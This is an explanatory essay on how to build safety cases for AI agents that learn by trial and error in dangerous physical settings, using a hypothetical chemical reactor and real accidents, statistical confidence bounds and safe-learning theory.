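# Safety assurance for AI agents in high-stakes physical operations: learning from consequences without unacceptable early errors

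## The problem: an agent that learns where mistakes are costly

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. This is harder for an AI agent, which here means an AI system that chooses actions in a physical operation and observes their results. The agent learns from those results, and in a chemical plant, a vehicle or a robot its early mistakes can injure people or wreck equipment. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research laboratory for the safety of physical AI, regard direct action on the environment as the most dangerous property of these systems because the results are often irreversible.

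In a hypothetical batch chemical reactor, operators load fixed amounts of raw material into a closed vessel, let them react, and empty the vessel before the next batch. The reaction gives off heat, and an AI agent sets the flow of coolant through a jacket around the vessel. Too much coolant slows the reaction and spoils the yield, but with too little, the temperature climbs. The hotter mixture reacts faster and gives off more heat, until no coolant flow can remove it fast enough. This runaway reaction is the mishap in this example, the harmful event whose probability someone has to bound. Each batch counts as one trial, and the owner wants fewer than 1 mishap in 10,000 batches.

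Runaway reactions have killed workers at real chemical plants. In December 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small maker of a gasoline additive in Jacksonville, Florida, ten minutes after its operator reported a cooling problem. The explosion killed four people and injured 32. No AI was involved. According to the federal investigation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the procedure called for cooling to start at about 360°F (182°C), only some 30°F below the point at which a second, far more violent reaction began (390°F, or 199°C). The Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) describes a November 2024 accident at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky. A vent valve stuck shut during a batch of a routine product, a sugar ingredient decomposed faster than the cooling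 water could control, and two workers died.

### How an agent learns from consequences

The agent reads the temperature, the pressure and how long the batch has been running, then takes an action, such as cutting the coolant flow by a tenth. A few minutes later, it sees the result in the temperature. An update then makes the agent more likely to repeat what worked in a similar situation and less likely to repeat what did not. Engineers call this kind of trial and error reinforcement learning, and the score that measures how well the agent did is called the reward. Part of the reward may arrive late. Lin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) note in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* that the quality of a batch is usually known only from laboratory analysis after it has ended.

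An agent that only repeats familiar actions learns nothing about the alternatives, so it must also explore by trying actions whose results it cannot predict. Lin and colleagues warn that the extensive random exploration of early training can be a safety hazard in the process industries. Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, say chemical and energy plants have yet to adopt reinforcement learning widely mainly because people distrust the exploration phase and engineers find it hard to see why the learned controller acts as it does.

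The update can change either the model's weights or its input. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output, and changes made to them in training persist. In-context learning instead adds a record of past situations, actions and results to the input, so the model behaves differently without any change to its weights. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses this as a policy, π(a | s, C), the probability of choosing action a in situation s given the context C. Each step adds an entry to the context with the situation, action and reward. For the reactor, C would be a log of earlier batches and the current one so far.

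Each form of learning has drawbacks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) points out that experience kept in the context is available on the next task without training, but the input has limited room. Changes to the weights take up no room, but they are expensive, and an update that helps with one task can harm performance on another. In tests on 109 tasks involving software, databases and a simulated laboratory, keeping past attempts in the context raised the average success of a nine-billion-parameter language model from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 51.6%. The agents that learned in context also looked things up less often, which saved effort, but they frequently skipped inspecting and verifying the current task. Skipping a check in a code repository may lead to a failed test, whereas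 on a reactor it may leave a stuck valve undetected.

### World models, calibration, safety cases and operating conditions

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from a given action in a given situation. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines its input as a history of interaction and, optionally, a candidate series of actions, and its output as a forecast of the relevant parts of the environment. For the reactor, the forecast would be a temperature curve and a probability of runaway for each proposed coolant setting. A forecast can look realistic and still be wrong about the action's effect. Suppose operators have always opened the coolant valve when the vessel ran hot. In their logs, high coolant flow coincides with high temperature, and a model that has learned only this correlation may predict that more coolant heats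 the mixture. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that assurance often depends on knowing what happens when conditions change, which correlations alone cannot show.

A world model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If it assigns a 1% chance to crossing a temperature limit on each of a thousand occasions, the temperature should cross the limit on about ten of them. Checking forecasts of 1 in 10,000 this way takes far more data than checking forecasts of 1%, because even if the model were perfect, tens of thousands of such forecasts would yield only a handful of the predicted events.

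A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For the reactor, the claim would be that the agent causes fewer than 1 runaway in 10,000 batches. The evidence would include test results and batch records, and the argument would explain why that evidence supports the claim and state its assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists kinds of evidence including testing, comparison with a baseline, expert judgement and data from real operation, but a new agent has no operational data yet.

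Operating conditions are the range of situations in which the owner permits the agent to act. For the reactor, they might be one recipe, one batch size, temperature sensors that work and a coolant supply below a certain temperature. These conditions should stay well inside what process engineers call the safe operating limits, the values of temperature or pressure at which troubleshooting stops and a predetermined emergency action begins. A safety case holds only within its operating conditions, and it is easy to leave them without noticing. T2 made its batches a third larger, starting with the 42nd. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record of further chemical or process analysis of the change, although the larger volume could release more energy and probably altered the cooling requirements.

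### How many batches without a mishap would be enough

If the agent completes n batches without a runaway, dividing mishaps by batches gives an estimated mishap rate of zero, which is probably too optimistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, recommend using an upper bound with a stated level of confidence instead.

To derive one, let p be the probability of a mishap in any one batch. Assume that p is the same for every batch and that the outcome of one batch has no influence on the next. A single batch then passes safely with probability 1 − p, and n batches in a row pass safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long record without mishaps becomes. The 95% bound is the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

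(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3.0, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3 / p

To show with 95% confidence that the probability p of a runaway is below 1 in 10,000 per batch, the reactor must run about 3/p, or 30,000, batches without one. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number of batches rises to about 46,000.

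*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" here means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the reactor is safe with 95% probability. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is an estimate, made before the first batch, of how likely the agent is to be safe. Bayesian inference then combines the prior with the record.

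At T2's busiest pace of three batches a week, the 30,000-batch demonstration would take about 190 years. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, twice as safe as the owner asks, would have only about a 22% chance of completing it without a runaway. After one runaway, meeting the same 95% bound would take a total of about 47,000 batches.

By the same arithmetic, T2's record was weak evidence of safety. The company announced a successful start-up after its 11th batch, but 11 batches without an explosion cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, an explosion rate of nearly one batch in four. By the eve of the accident, T2 had made 133 batches at the larger size, enough to support an upper bound of about 1 in 44. Including warnings makes the record look worse. Three of the first ten batches heated up unexpectedly, and one of those was an uncontrolled runaway that did not burst the vessel. Bishop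 and colleagues observe that safety analysts would usually want to count potential accidents as mishaps, though often only serious accidents are logged. For the invented reactor, therefore, every runaway counts as a mishap, even if the vessel holds.

Both assumptions behind the bound are open to doubt. Successive batches may share a shipment of raw material or a cooling jacket slowly filling with mineral scale, in which case 30,000 batches provide less information than 30,000 independent trials. Bishop and colleagues treat independence as an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare. Clustered failures are a bigger problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures increase the further testing needed to restore confidence.

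The assumption of a constant p is a more serious problem for an agent that learns. Every update may change how the agent behaves, so the record from early batches may not describe the agent that runs batch 20,000. The later version may be better, but the bound cannot establish that. The same problem arises with fixed weights if a growing context changes the agent's choices.

### The evidence comes from operation

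The owner wants to see the agent's record before letting it run the reactor, but the agent can only build that record by running the reactor. The test is also dangerous, because it exposes a bad agent by letting an accident happen. An agent that causes a runaway in one in a thousand batches would, on average, run for about a thousand batches before anyone found out.

Self-driving cars present the same difficulty on a larger scale. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. According to a calculation cited by Bishop and colleagues, a developer would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle does no worse. Civil aviation is stricter still, limiting the probability of catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. Western regulators accept a demonstration that developers followed high-quality practices, rather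 than requiring statistical proof that design faults will stay within that limit. This approach is hard to apply to a learning agent because machine learning undermines the mature methods engineers use to verify conventional software.

Well-founded confidence gained before operation can reduce the amount of failure-free operation needed. In the car example, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicles are a hundred times safer than the target needs 69 million fatality-free miles, instead of 275 million, to become 95% confident that they meet it. The owner can also start with a limited period of operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a newly certified aircraft type needs enough confidence only for its first months in a small fleet, and that safe flights in those months then support confidence in the next period. For the reactor, this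 would mean permission to run a limited number of batches, up to a confidence horizon, which is the amount of future operation for which the required confidence of no mishap still holds.

Either way, the owner needs some confidence before the first batch. It could come from a world model that has passed demanding tests, which would let the owner rule out a dangerous coolant setting before anyone tries it. It could also come from pre-training the agent on data or simulations from similar reactors, so that it starts with experience it did not have to gain through its own accidents. T2's history shows how such experience can miss the danger. The company's chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre vessel and reported that the temperature never exceeded 380°F. A model trained on those records would have had no data on the reaction that begins above 390°F, and little basis for predicting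 that the full-size vessel would need cooling when the small one had not.

In-context learning, the third candidate, lets an assessor examine a fixed set of weights in advance, while the agent still adapts to the particular reactor as its log grows. But the log can go out of date, and *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) identifies excessive trust in stale context as a characteristic failure of these agents. For example, records of batches run before scale built up in the cooling jacket would be a poor guide to how much coolant the reactor needs now.

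After following the reactor from here to full operation, a reader should be able to judge how strong the evidence from each of these sources is and whether it can support a safety case by itself. The reader should also be able to say how many early errors, if any, an owner can accept, which actions to withhold from the agent while it learns, and how many safe batches in a row justify giving it more to do.

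## Why organisations cannot accept a new learner's early errors

Suppose the reactor agent improves with every batch. Its first batch carries a 1% chance of a runaway, and the chance on batch n is

pₙ = 0.01 / √n

By batch 100 the chance has dropped to 1 in 1,000. It reaches the owner's target of 1 in 10,000 at batch 10,000, when √n is 100. The formula is invented, but human and machine learners commonly follow the same pattern of fast gains at first and slow ones later.

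Adding up the chances gives the number of runaways to expect on the way. The sum of 1/√n over the first N batches is very close to 2√N − 1.46, so

expected runaways in the first N batches ≈ 0.01 × (2√N − 1.46)

The expected number of runaways is 0.19 over the first 100 batches, compared with 0.01 for an agent already at the target, and reaches about 2 by batch 10,000. The chance of at least one runaway is 17% in the first 100 batches and 86% before the agent meets the target. These runaways are the agent's early errors, meaning the mistakes a learner makes before it becomes competent, along with their frequency and severity.

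The chance of a runaway in an agent's first batch strongly affects how many runaways to expect while it learns. On a curve of this shape, an agent that starts with chance a reaches a target t after (a/t)² batches, with roughly 2a²/t expected runaways along the way. Lowering the starting chance from 1% to 0.1% lets the agent meet a target of 1 in 10,000 after 100 batches, with 0.02 expected runaways instead of 2. If the starting chance stays at 1% but the target tightens to 1 in 100,000, the agent needs a million batches, with about 20 expected runaways. The owner therefore gains a lot from any knowledge the agent has before its first batch, especially since an agent that starts with none cannot learn safely.

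### Averages, severity and copies

Later safe batches eventually offset a few early runaways in the agent's record, but very slowly. The agent's average rate over all its batches falls to 1 in 10,000 at about batch 40,000, after some 4 expected runaways. At three batches a week, that would take around 250 years. An explosion in the first year is also an irreparable error, a mistake that no later good performance can make up for, because later safe batches do nothing for the people it killed.

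The law also responds to individual harms before a long-run average is known. Fennell's *Accidents and Aggregates* describes tort law, under which injured people claim damages, as a response to discrete harmful events, although courts still have to decide how much of the injurer's other conduct to consider. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, accepts that a plant may need periods of heightened risk. But the operator should not justify such a period solely by averaging the risk over a longer time, or solely by pointing out that it is short. The operator should also have a way to reverse the situation or recover control, and inspectors should be cautious when an operator keeps extending the period. The draft was written with plant modifications and decommissioning in mind. It does not give an agent's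 learning period as an example, but such a period fits the description well.

A limit on frequency alone would also miss differences in severity. Two agents might each cause one runaway reaction in 1,000 batches. If one reduces the coolant late in the batch, when little raw material remains, the reaction may only open a relief valve. If the other shuts the coolant off near the start, the vessel may burst. In the T2 Laboratories explosion, 28 of the 32 people injured worked at neighbouring businesses. A limit on early errors therefore needs a separate allowance for each level of harm, with a much smaller one for harm that reaches people outside the plant.

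Early errors are a greater risk when many sites use copies of the same agent. A human trainee who misunderstands a gauge makes that mistake at one plant, but if twenty plants install an agent with the same misunderstanding, one contaminated shipment of raw material could send several reactors into runaway in the same week. Something similar has happened on the roads, though without injuries. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases in which Waymo's driverless taxis had illegally passed its stopped school buses, some after the company had changed the software to prevent it.

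Twenty agents learning separately would cause an expected 3.7 runaways in total over their first 100 batches each. If the plants pooled their data and one shared agent learned from all 2,000 batches in turn, the expected total would fall to about 0.9. But a wrong lesson would also reach every plant with the next update. In aviation, under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic. By that standard, an error shared by twenty copies of an agent would count as a single failure, even if it caused an explosion at all twenty plants.

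### Organisations that learn without accidents

Some organisations run dangerous technology every day and almost never have a serious accident. In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study how they avoid accidents. The group chose air traffic control, flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and the electricity operations of a Californian utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, later adding its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. Bourrier (2011) points out in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* that the label originally applied only to hazardous organisations from which society demanded operation without failures, because one failure could end the whole industry.

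Most organisations learn by trying something, seeing what goes wrong and adjusting. High-reliability organisations are reluctant to learn their main task this way, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial" (Roberts, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a history of the research by one of its founders). *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes what they attempt instead as "trials without errors".

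These organisations have other ways to learn. Roberts lists the experience of others, near misses and simulation, in addition to their own routine experience. In a simulator, a crew can rehearse an emergency that would be too dangerous to stage. Hospitals have adopted the idea, and *Simulation training in radiation oncology* describes exercises that reproduce the urgency of a clinical situation without a patient present. Supervision continues after training. On the carriers, a second crew member watches the first.

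People can learn from a near miss without suffering an accident, provided that they recognise it. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* (Kutsch, Siala and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 103 managers at a European defence organisation about how they respond to near misses and accidents. It cites earlier research in which people who saw a near miss as an accident that had almost happened were more likely to correct the cause. But people can also see the same event as proof that the system works. A learning agent could easily make the same mistake. If a batch came within a few degrees of a runaway reaction but gave an excellent yield, a reward based on yield would train the agent to do the same again.

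Less of this carries over to a new learner than the research might suggest, because the studies show how a competent organisation stays reliable rather than how a beginner becomes competent without accidents. Roberts acknowledges that researchers in this field mostly pick organisations they already believe to be reliable, and that the Berkeley group knew little about the past of the ones it studied. All of them had taken many years to become so good. In the 1930s, for example, American air traffic controllers tracked aircraft with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, and had no direct radio link to the pilots.

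The findings are also disputed. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. According to Bourrier, he later accused the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the people they observed to judge them objectively. The methods are still usable despite this dispute, and the reactor's owner can have the agent do much of its learning from a simulator, other plants' accident records and near misses. How much the agent learns this way depends on how closely those sources resemble the real vessel.

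Plants do hire human novices, who make mistakes. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, observe that safety practice treats human error as unavoidable but manageable, and that systems are designed to limit the damage it does. They recommend the same approach for agents built on generative AI. They also warn that a small change in such an agent's input can produce a large change in its output, so safeguards designed for human trainees' mistakes may not catch the agent's.

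### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Four days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), arguing that trial without error is a bad ideal because people who may not act until they know the outcome can never do anything new. He thought the steam engine would not have survived such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people use them and find the faults. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from, and more faults remain.

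Wildavsky developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which Short (1990) reviewed at length in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. The book contrasts anticipation (preventing harm in advance) with resilience (recovering from harm and learning from it). It favours resilience unless people can both predict the danger well and know what to do about it. It argues that policies should be judged by their net benefit, because demanding no harm at all also rules out the benefits, including benefits to safety. Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" is that a system as a whole stays safe only if its parts take risks and some of them fail.

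Short accepts much of this, including the need to sample the unknown in small doses, but objects that net benefit doesn't account for who gets hurt. People harmed by someone else's errors will take little comfort from a vague gain to society. Short also doubts that society has become safer mainly by trying things out. Scientists discovered many hazards through deliberate monitoring, often because governments were actively trying to anticipate harm.

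The weakness that matters most for AI agents is in the rule of sacrifice. As Short notes, backups and competing parts protect the whole only if they fail independently. Copies of one agent do not fail independently. Wildavsky would probably have agreed that this is a problem. In the 1979 letter, he preferred a variety of energy sources, so that society could cope with a surprise in any one of them, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the industry. The same reasoning counts against putting one agent in charge of twenty reactors.

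The reactor also seems to fall under Wildavsky's own exception, because chemists can predict that an undercooled batch of a known recipe will run away, and they know how to stop it. Anticipation is therefore the better strategy for that danger. Trial and error still has a place in the same plant. Lowering the coolant flow by 2% when the temperature is well inside its limits is a small experiment that an operator can undo, but it is hard to know in advance which trials are that small.

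### Risk limits in numbers

Several industries have put figures on the risk they will tolerate. The British limits below mark the edge of what ONR considers unacceptable.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US airliner systems | Major failure, possibly with injuries | about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| | Hazardous failure, with serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
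| | Catastrophic failure, with multiple deaths | about 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| British nuclear sites | Death of a given worker, from all sources of risk | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| | Death of a given member of the public, from all sources of risk | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| | Radiation accidents that kill 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Protective functions in process plants | Failure to act when needed, safety integrity level 1 | 1 in 10 |
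| | The same, level 2 | 1 in 100 |
| | The same, level 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| US commercial rocket launches | Expected casualties among the public | 1 in 10,000 launches |

In aviation, each step up in severity divides the permitted frequency of a failure by 100. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the strictest limit comes from a target of fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could kill, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The limit is an average over the operating life of every aircraft of the type, but the ban on catastrophic single failures applies on every flight, so the averaging does not make early errors acceptable. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines, and a calculation that meets them may not be enough to win approval.

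The British figures come from a framework for industry in general that the Health and Safety Executive published in 2001. ONR considers a risk of death below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable. Between that level and the upper limit, the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Under the international standard IEC 61511, the owner of a process plant estimates how often a dangerous event would occur without protection, decides what frequency is tolerable, and installs protective functions reliable enough to reduce the frequency to that level. One such function is an emergency system that floods a reactor with cold liquid. A function's safety integrity level is a measure of how reliable it has to be.

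An owner can use these figures to set a limit for the reactor. A worker's yearly risk of death from runaways is

r = m × p × d

where m is the number of batches per year with the worker present, p is the chance of a runaway per batch, and d is the chance that a runaway kills that worker. Take 156 batches a year and suppose that d is 1 in 20. At the owner's target of 1 in 10,000, r is about 1 in 1,300, just inside the British limit for workers. In the learning agent's first year the expected number of runaways is 0.24, and r is about 1 in 85, nearly twelve times the limit. The agent would not come inside it until about batch 6,000, after 39 years.

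Either of two quick changes would bring the first year within the limit. Moving the worker to a distant control room, so that d falls to 1 in 2,000, lowers r to about 1 in 8,500. A level 2 emergency cooling system has the same effect on r if it is independent of the agent and fails at most once in 100 emergencies. It also protects the vessel, whereas the control room protects only the worker. In either case, the limit has to hold in every year, including the first, and the owner needs a second limit on the total number of runaways across all the plants that use the agent. If this second limit were 0.01 runaways for the first 100 batches, the number expected from an agent at the target, the learner would use it all up on its first batch.

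### A robotaxi and a rocket

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its cars had driven more than 5 million miles without a driver, and it reported fewer collisions per mile than human drivers. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

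Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and within days the company halted driverless operation nationwide. It recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. All this followed one collision, which another driver had started, despite the millions of miles Cruise's cars had driven.

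The department gave two kinds of reason for the suspension: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The company's first accounts of the collision left out the dragging, and it later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to federal investigators. Nobody can say how the regulators would have treated the same collision after a full and prompt disclosure, so the case alone does not show that the public tolerates no errors from a machine.

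Six months before the Cruise collision, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket for the first time, from the coast of Texas. Several engines failed, and the rocket tumbled and broke apart about four minutes after lift-off. The launch also wrecked the pad and threw concrete over the surrounding area. The FAA required an investigation and 63 corrective actions, then licensed another launch that November, in which SpaceX again lost both stages. The company described the losses as useful data and continued testing.

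The rocket failed far more violently than the car, but nobody was on board, and the authorities had closed the nearby road, the beach, and the waters and airspace under its path. The pedestrian in San Francisco had not agreed to any risk and had no way to keep clear. Cruise's permits allowed it to carry passengers through a city on the understanding that its cars were ready to do so. SpaceX's licence was for a test, and the FAA had assessed the danger to the public on the assumption that the rocket might break up. American launch companies must also insure against third-party claims before they fly, so money for damages is already in place if an accident happens.

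The risk to outsiders also explains why the FAA later tightened its restrictions on SpaceX, even though the company's method of learning had not changed. In January 2025, a Starship broke up over the Caribbean. Airliners had to divert, and debris fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands, causing minor damage to one car. The FAA grounded the rocket until it had reviewed the failure, and for a flight that May it nearly doubled the length of the zone closed to aircraft, to 1,600 nautical miles.

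A chemical company could copy the rocket engineers and let the agent make its first mistakes in a small, remote vessel behind a blast wall. This is sensible as long as the vessel behaves like the production reactor, but T2's one-litre test vessel did not.

### What waiting costs

Keeping a learner out of operation can also kill people, if the learner would soon have been safer than whoever does the work now. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, compared releasing self-driving cars on American roads once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It modelled hundreds of scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and spread. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in many cases over half a million more.

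The result depends on the cars continuing to improve after release, and on people continuing to buy and permit them despite the deaths they cause. If cars only 10% safer than human drivers replaced most of those drivers, they would still cause tens of thousands of deaths a year. Public acceptance of this looks doubtful. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) concluded from a survey in China that the cars would need to be four to five times as safe as human drivers before the public tolerated them. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. One badly handled collision ended Cruise's whole programme, so releasing the cars early may delay their benefits.

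Regulators have shown more patience with Waymo, which expanded slowly, city by city. Kusano and colleagues, several of them Waymo employees, found in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles of driving, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. When the school-bus violations became public, the company recalled its software and kept operating. A good record and open reporting seem to make regulators somewhat more tolerant of errors, although none of these errors had killed a child.

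RAND's argument also doesn't support releasing a learner that is worse than the people it replaces, since its cars are safer than human drivers from the first day. Whether the argument supports using the reactor agent depends on how safe the human operators are. If they cause a runaway in 1 of every 1,000 batches, the agent becomes safer than they are at batch 100 and has made up for its extra early runaways by about batch 370. Over 10,000 batches it would cause 2 runaways where they would have caused 10, so refusing to use it is the more dangerous choice. Real operators can be that bad or worse, as at T2, where the explosion came on the 175th batch. If the operators already meet the target of 1 in 10,000, the agent needs 10,000 batches to match them and about 40,000 to make up for its early errors, so the owner loses no safety by waiting. In both cases, it would be safer still to leave the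 operators in charge while the agent learns from their records and in simulation, because any reduction in its first-batch risk also means it becomes safer than they are sooner.

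## What an agent must be given before it can learn safely

No learning method can guarantee a safe start for an agent that knows nothing about its reactor, as a short argument about two untried actions shows. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that a learner can recover from any error.

### Regret

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, the total reward a reference policy would have collected minus the total the learner collected. The reference is often the best possible policy. A "no-regret" learner still makes mistakes. The term means only that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

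By that standard, the reactor agent whose chance of a runaway falls as 0.01/√n is a no-regret learner. Its average loss per batch, compared with that of an operator who never causes a runaway, approaches zero, but the expected total number of runaways keeps rising, from 2 after 10,000 batches to 20 after a million.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful, and that most algorithms with guarantees essentially try every behaviour to see what works. Some definitions of regret leave out the damage from past mistakes, because they compare the learner with the best policy starting from the learner's current state. Under these definitions, an agent that has destroyed its reactor has no further regret, because no action could now do better.

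### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show what goes wrong without that assumption. An agent chooses between two actions it has never tried. One leads permanently to Heaven, where the agent receives a high reward at every step, and the other leads permanently to Hell, where it receives a low one.

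Let the rewards be 1 and 0, and suppose the agent picks the left-hand action with probability q. In world A that action leads to Heaven, and in world B it leads to Hell. Both worlds look identical before the choice, so q must be the same in both. The agent's chance of ending in Hell is 1 − q in world A and q in world B. These add up to 1, so in at least one world the chance is a half or more, and the expected regret there is at least

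(T − 1) / 2

This grows in proportion to T, so the agent is not a no-regret learner. A better algorithm can't help, because the agent can tell the two worlds apart only by making the irreversible choice.

For the reactor, the two actions might be untested cooling schedules for a new recipe, one of which raises the yield while the other bursts the vessel. The owner could instead keep the present schedule, which is safe, but then the agent would never find the better one. To improve safely, the agent needs either some information about an action before taking it or a way to recover afterwards.

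### Errors the agent can undo

The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from any mistake, either because someone returns it to a starting state after each attempt or because it can reach every state from every other. The agent can then try everything, and no-regret guarantees follow.

Treating each batch as a separate attempt is reasonable for most of the agent's errors, because operators empty the vessel and start again. The owner could show that this assumption holds for a batch with a poor yield. It holds less well for the cooling jacket, where mineral scale carries over from one batch to the next, and it fails for a burst vessel, which is the error the safety case is about.

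### A known safety constraint

Researchers often describe safe learning as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent earns a reward and may also incur a cost, which measures harm. It must find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget d. Because reward and cost are counted separately, a high reward cannot make up for exceeding the budget.

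If the designers know exactly which actions cause harm, they can forbid them from the start. The reactor's owner knows only part of this. Laboratory tests can show the temperature at which a dangerous reaction begins, if the tests reach that temperature, but the agent still has to learn which coolant settings will let this particular vessel get that hot.

The choice of cost also matters. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a limit on expected cost is not the same as a limit on probability. Suppose each minute above the temperature limit costs 1 and the budget is 0.1 per batch. An agent that exceeds the limit for six seconds in every batch meets the budget, but so does one that exceeds it for 100 minutes in one batch out of 1,000. The owner should instead assign a cost of 1 to any batch with a runaway and 0 to every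 other batch, which makes the expected cost equal to the probability of a runaway.

Forecasts can hide the same danger. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner given only the average outcome of each action cannot avoid an irreversible outcome. For example, two coolant settings might both have an average peak of 150°C, but one reaches 150°C in every batch, while the other reaches 148°C in 99 batches out of 100 and 348°C in the remaining one.

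Mestres and colleagues prove a guarantee for limits on probability. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later version stays within a small margin of the limit, provided that the agent completes enough trial runs before each update. For a limit on the chance of a runaway, the number of runs must be at least

N = 2 ln(4/δ) / ε²

where ε is the error allowed in estimating that chance, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails at any one update. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and δ at 1%, N is about 1.2 billion batches per update. Only a simulator could supply them. The researchers trained their own controllers in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. They acknowledge that this practical version does not meet all the assumptions of their theorems.

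Other methods offer weaker guarantees. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested several constrained-learning algorithms and found that most struggled to settle on a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the constraint boundary. A policy can be much safer once training is finished. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) recorded no violation of a hard constraint in 5,000 test episodes, although the robot broke a softer joint-position limit 6.45% of the time. By the 3/p rule, 5,000 clean episodes support an upper bound on the hard-constraint violation rate of about 1 in 1,700 per episode, and only for conditions like those in the test. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) warns that such guarantees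 weaken when conditions change and often fail in unfamiliar states. It adds a safety filter, a separate component that checks and corrects each action as the robot runs.

### Risk that changes smoothly

An agent can learn about an untried action from a similar one if small changes in the action produce only small changes in the risk. Safe Bayesian optimisation uses this assumption to move outwards from a setting already known to be safe.

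Suppose a coolant flow of 100 litres per minute gives a peak temperature of 140°C, and the limit is 160°C. Engineers are confident that cutting the flow by 1 litre per minute raises the peak by at most 4°C. The agent has 20°C to spare, so it can safely reduce the flow to 95 litres per minute. There it measures a peak of 143°C, which leaves 17°C to spare, so it can go down to 91. Each measurement enlarges the range of settings known to be safe, and the steps get shorter as the temperature nears the limit. The full method replaces the fixed 4°C with a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a range of likely peak temperatures for every untried setting. The agent tries a setting only if the top of that range is within the limit.

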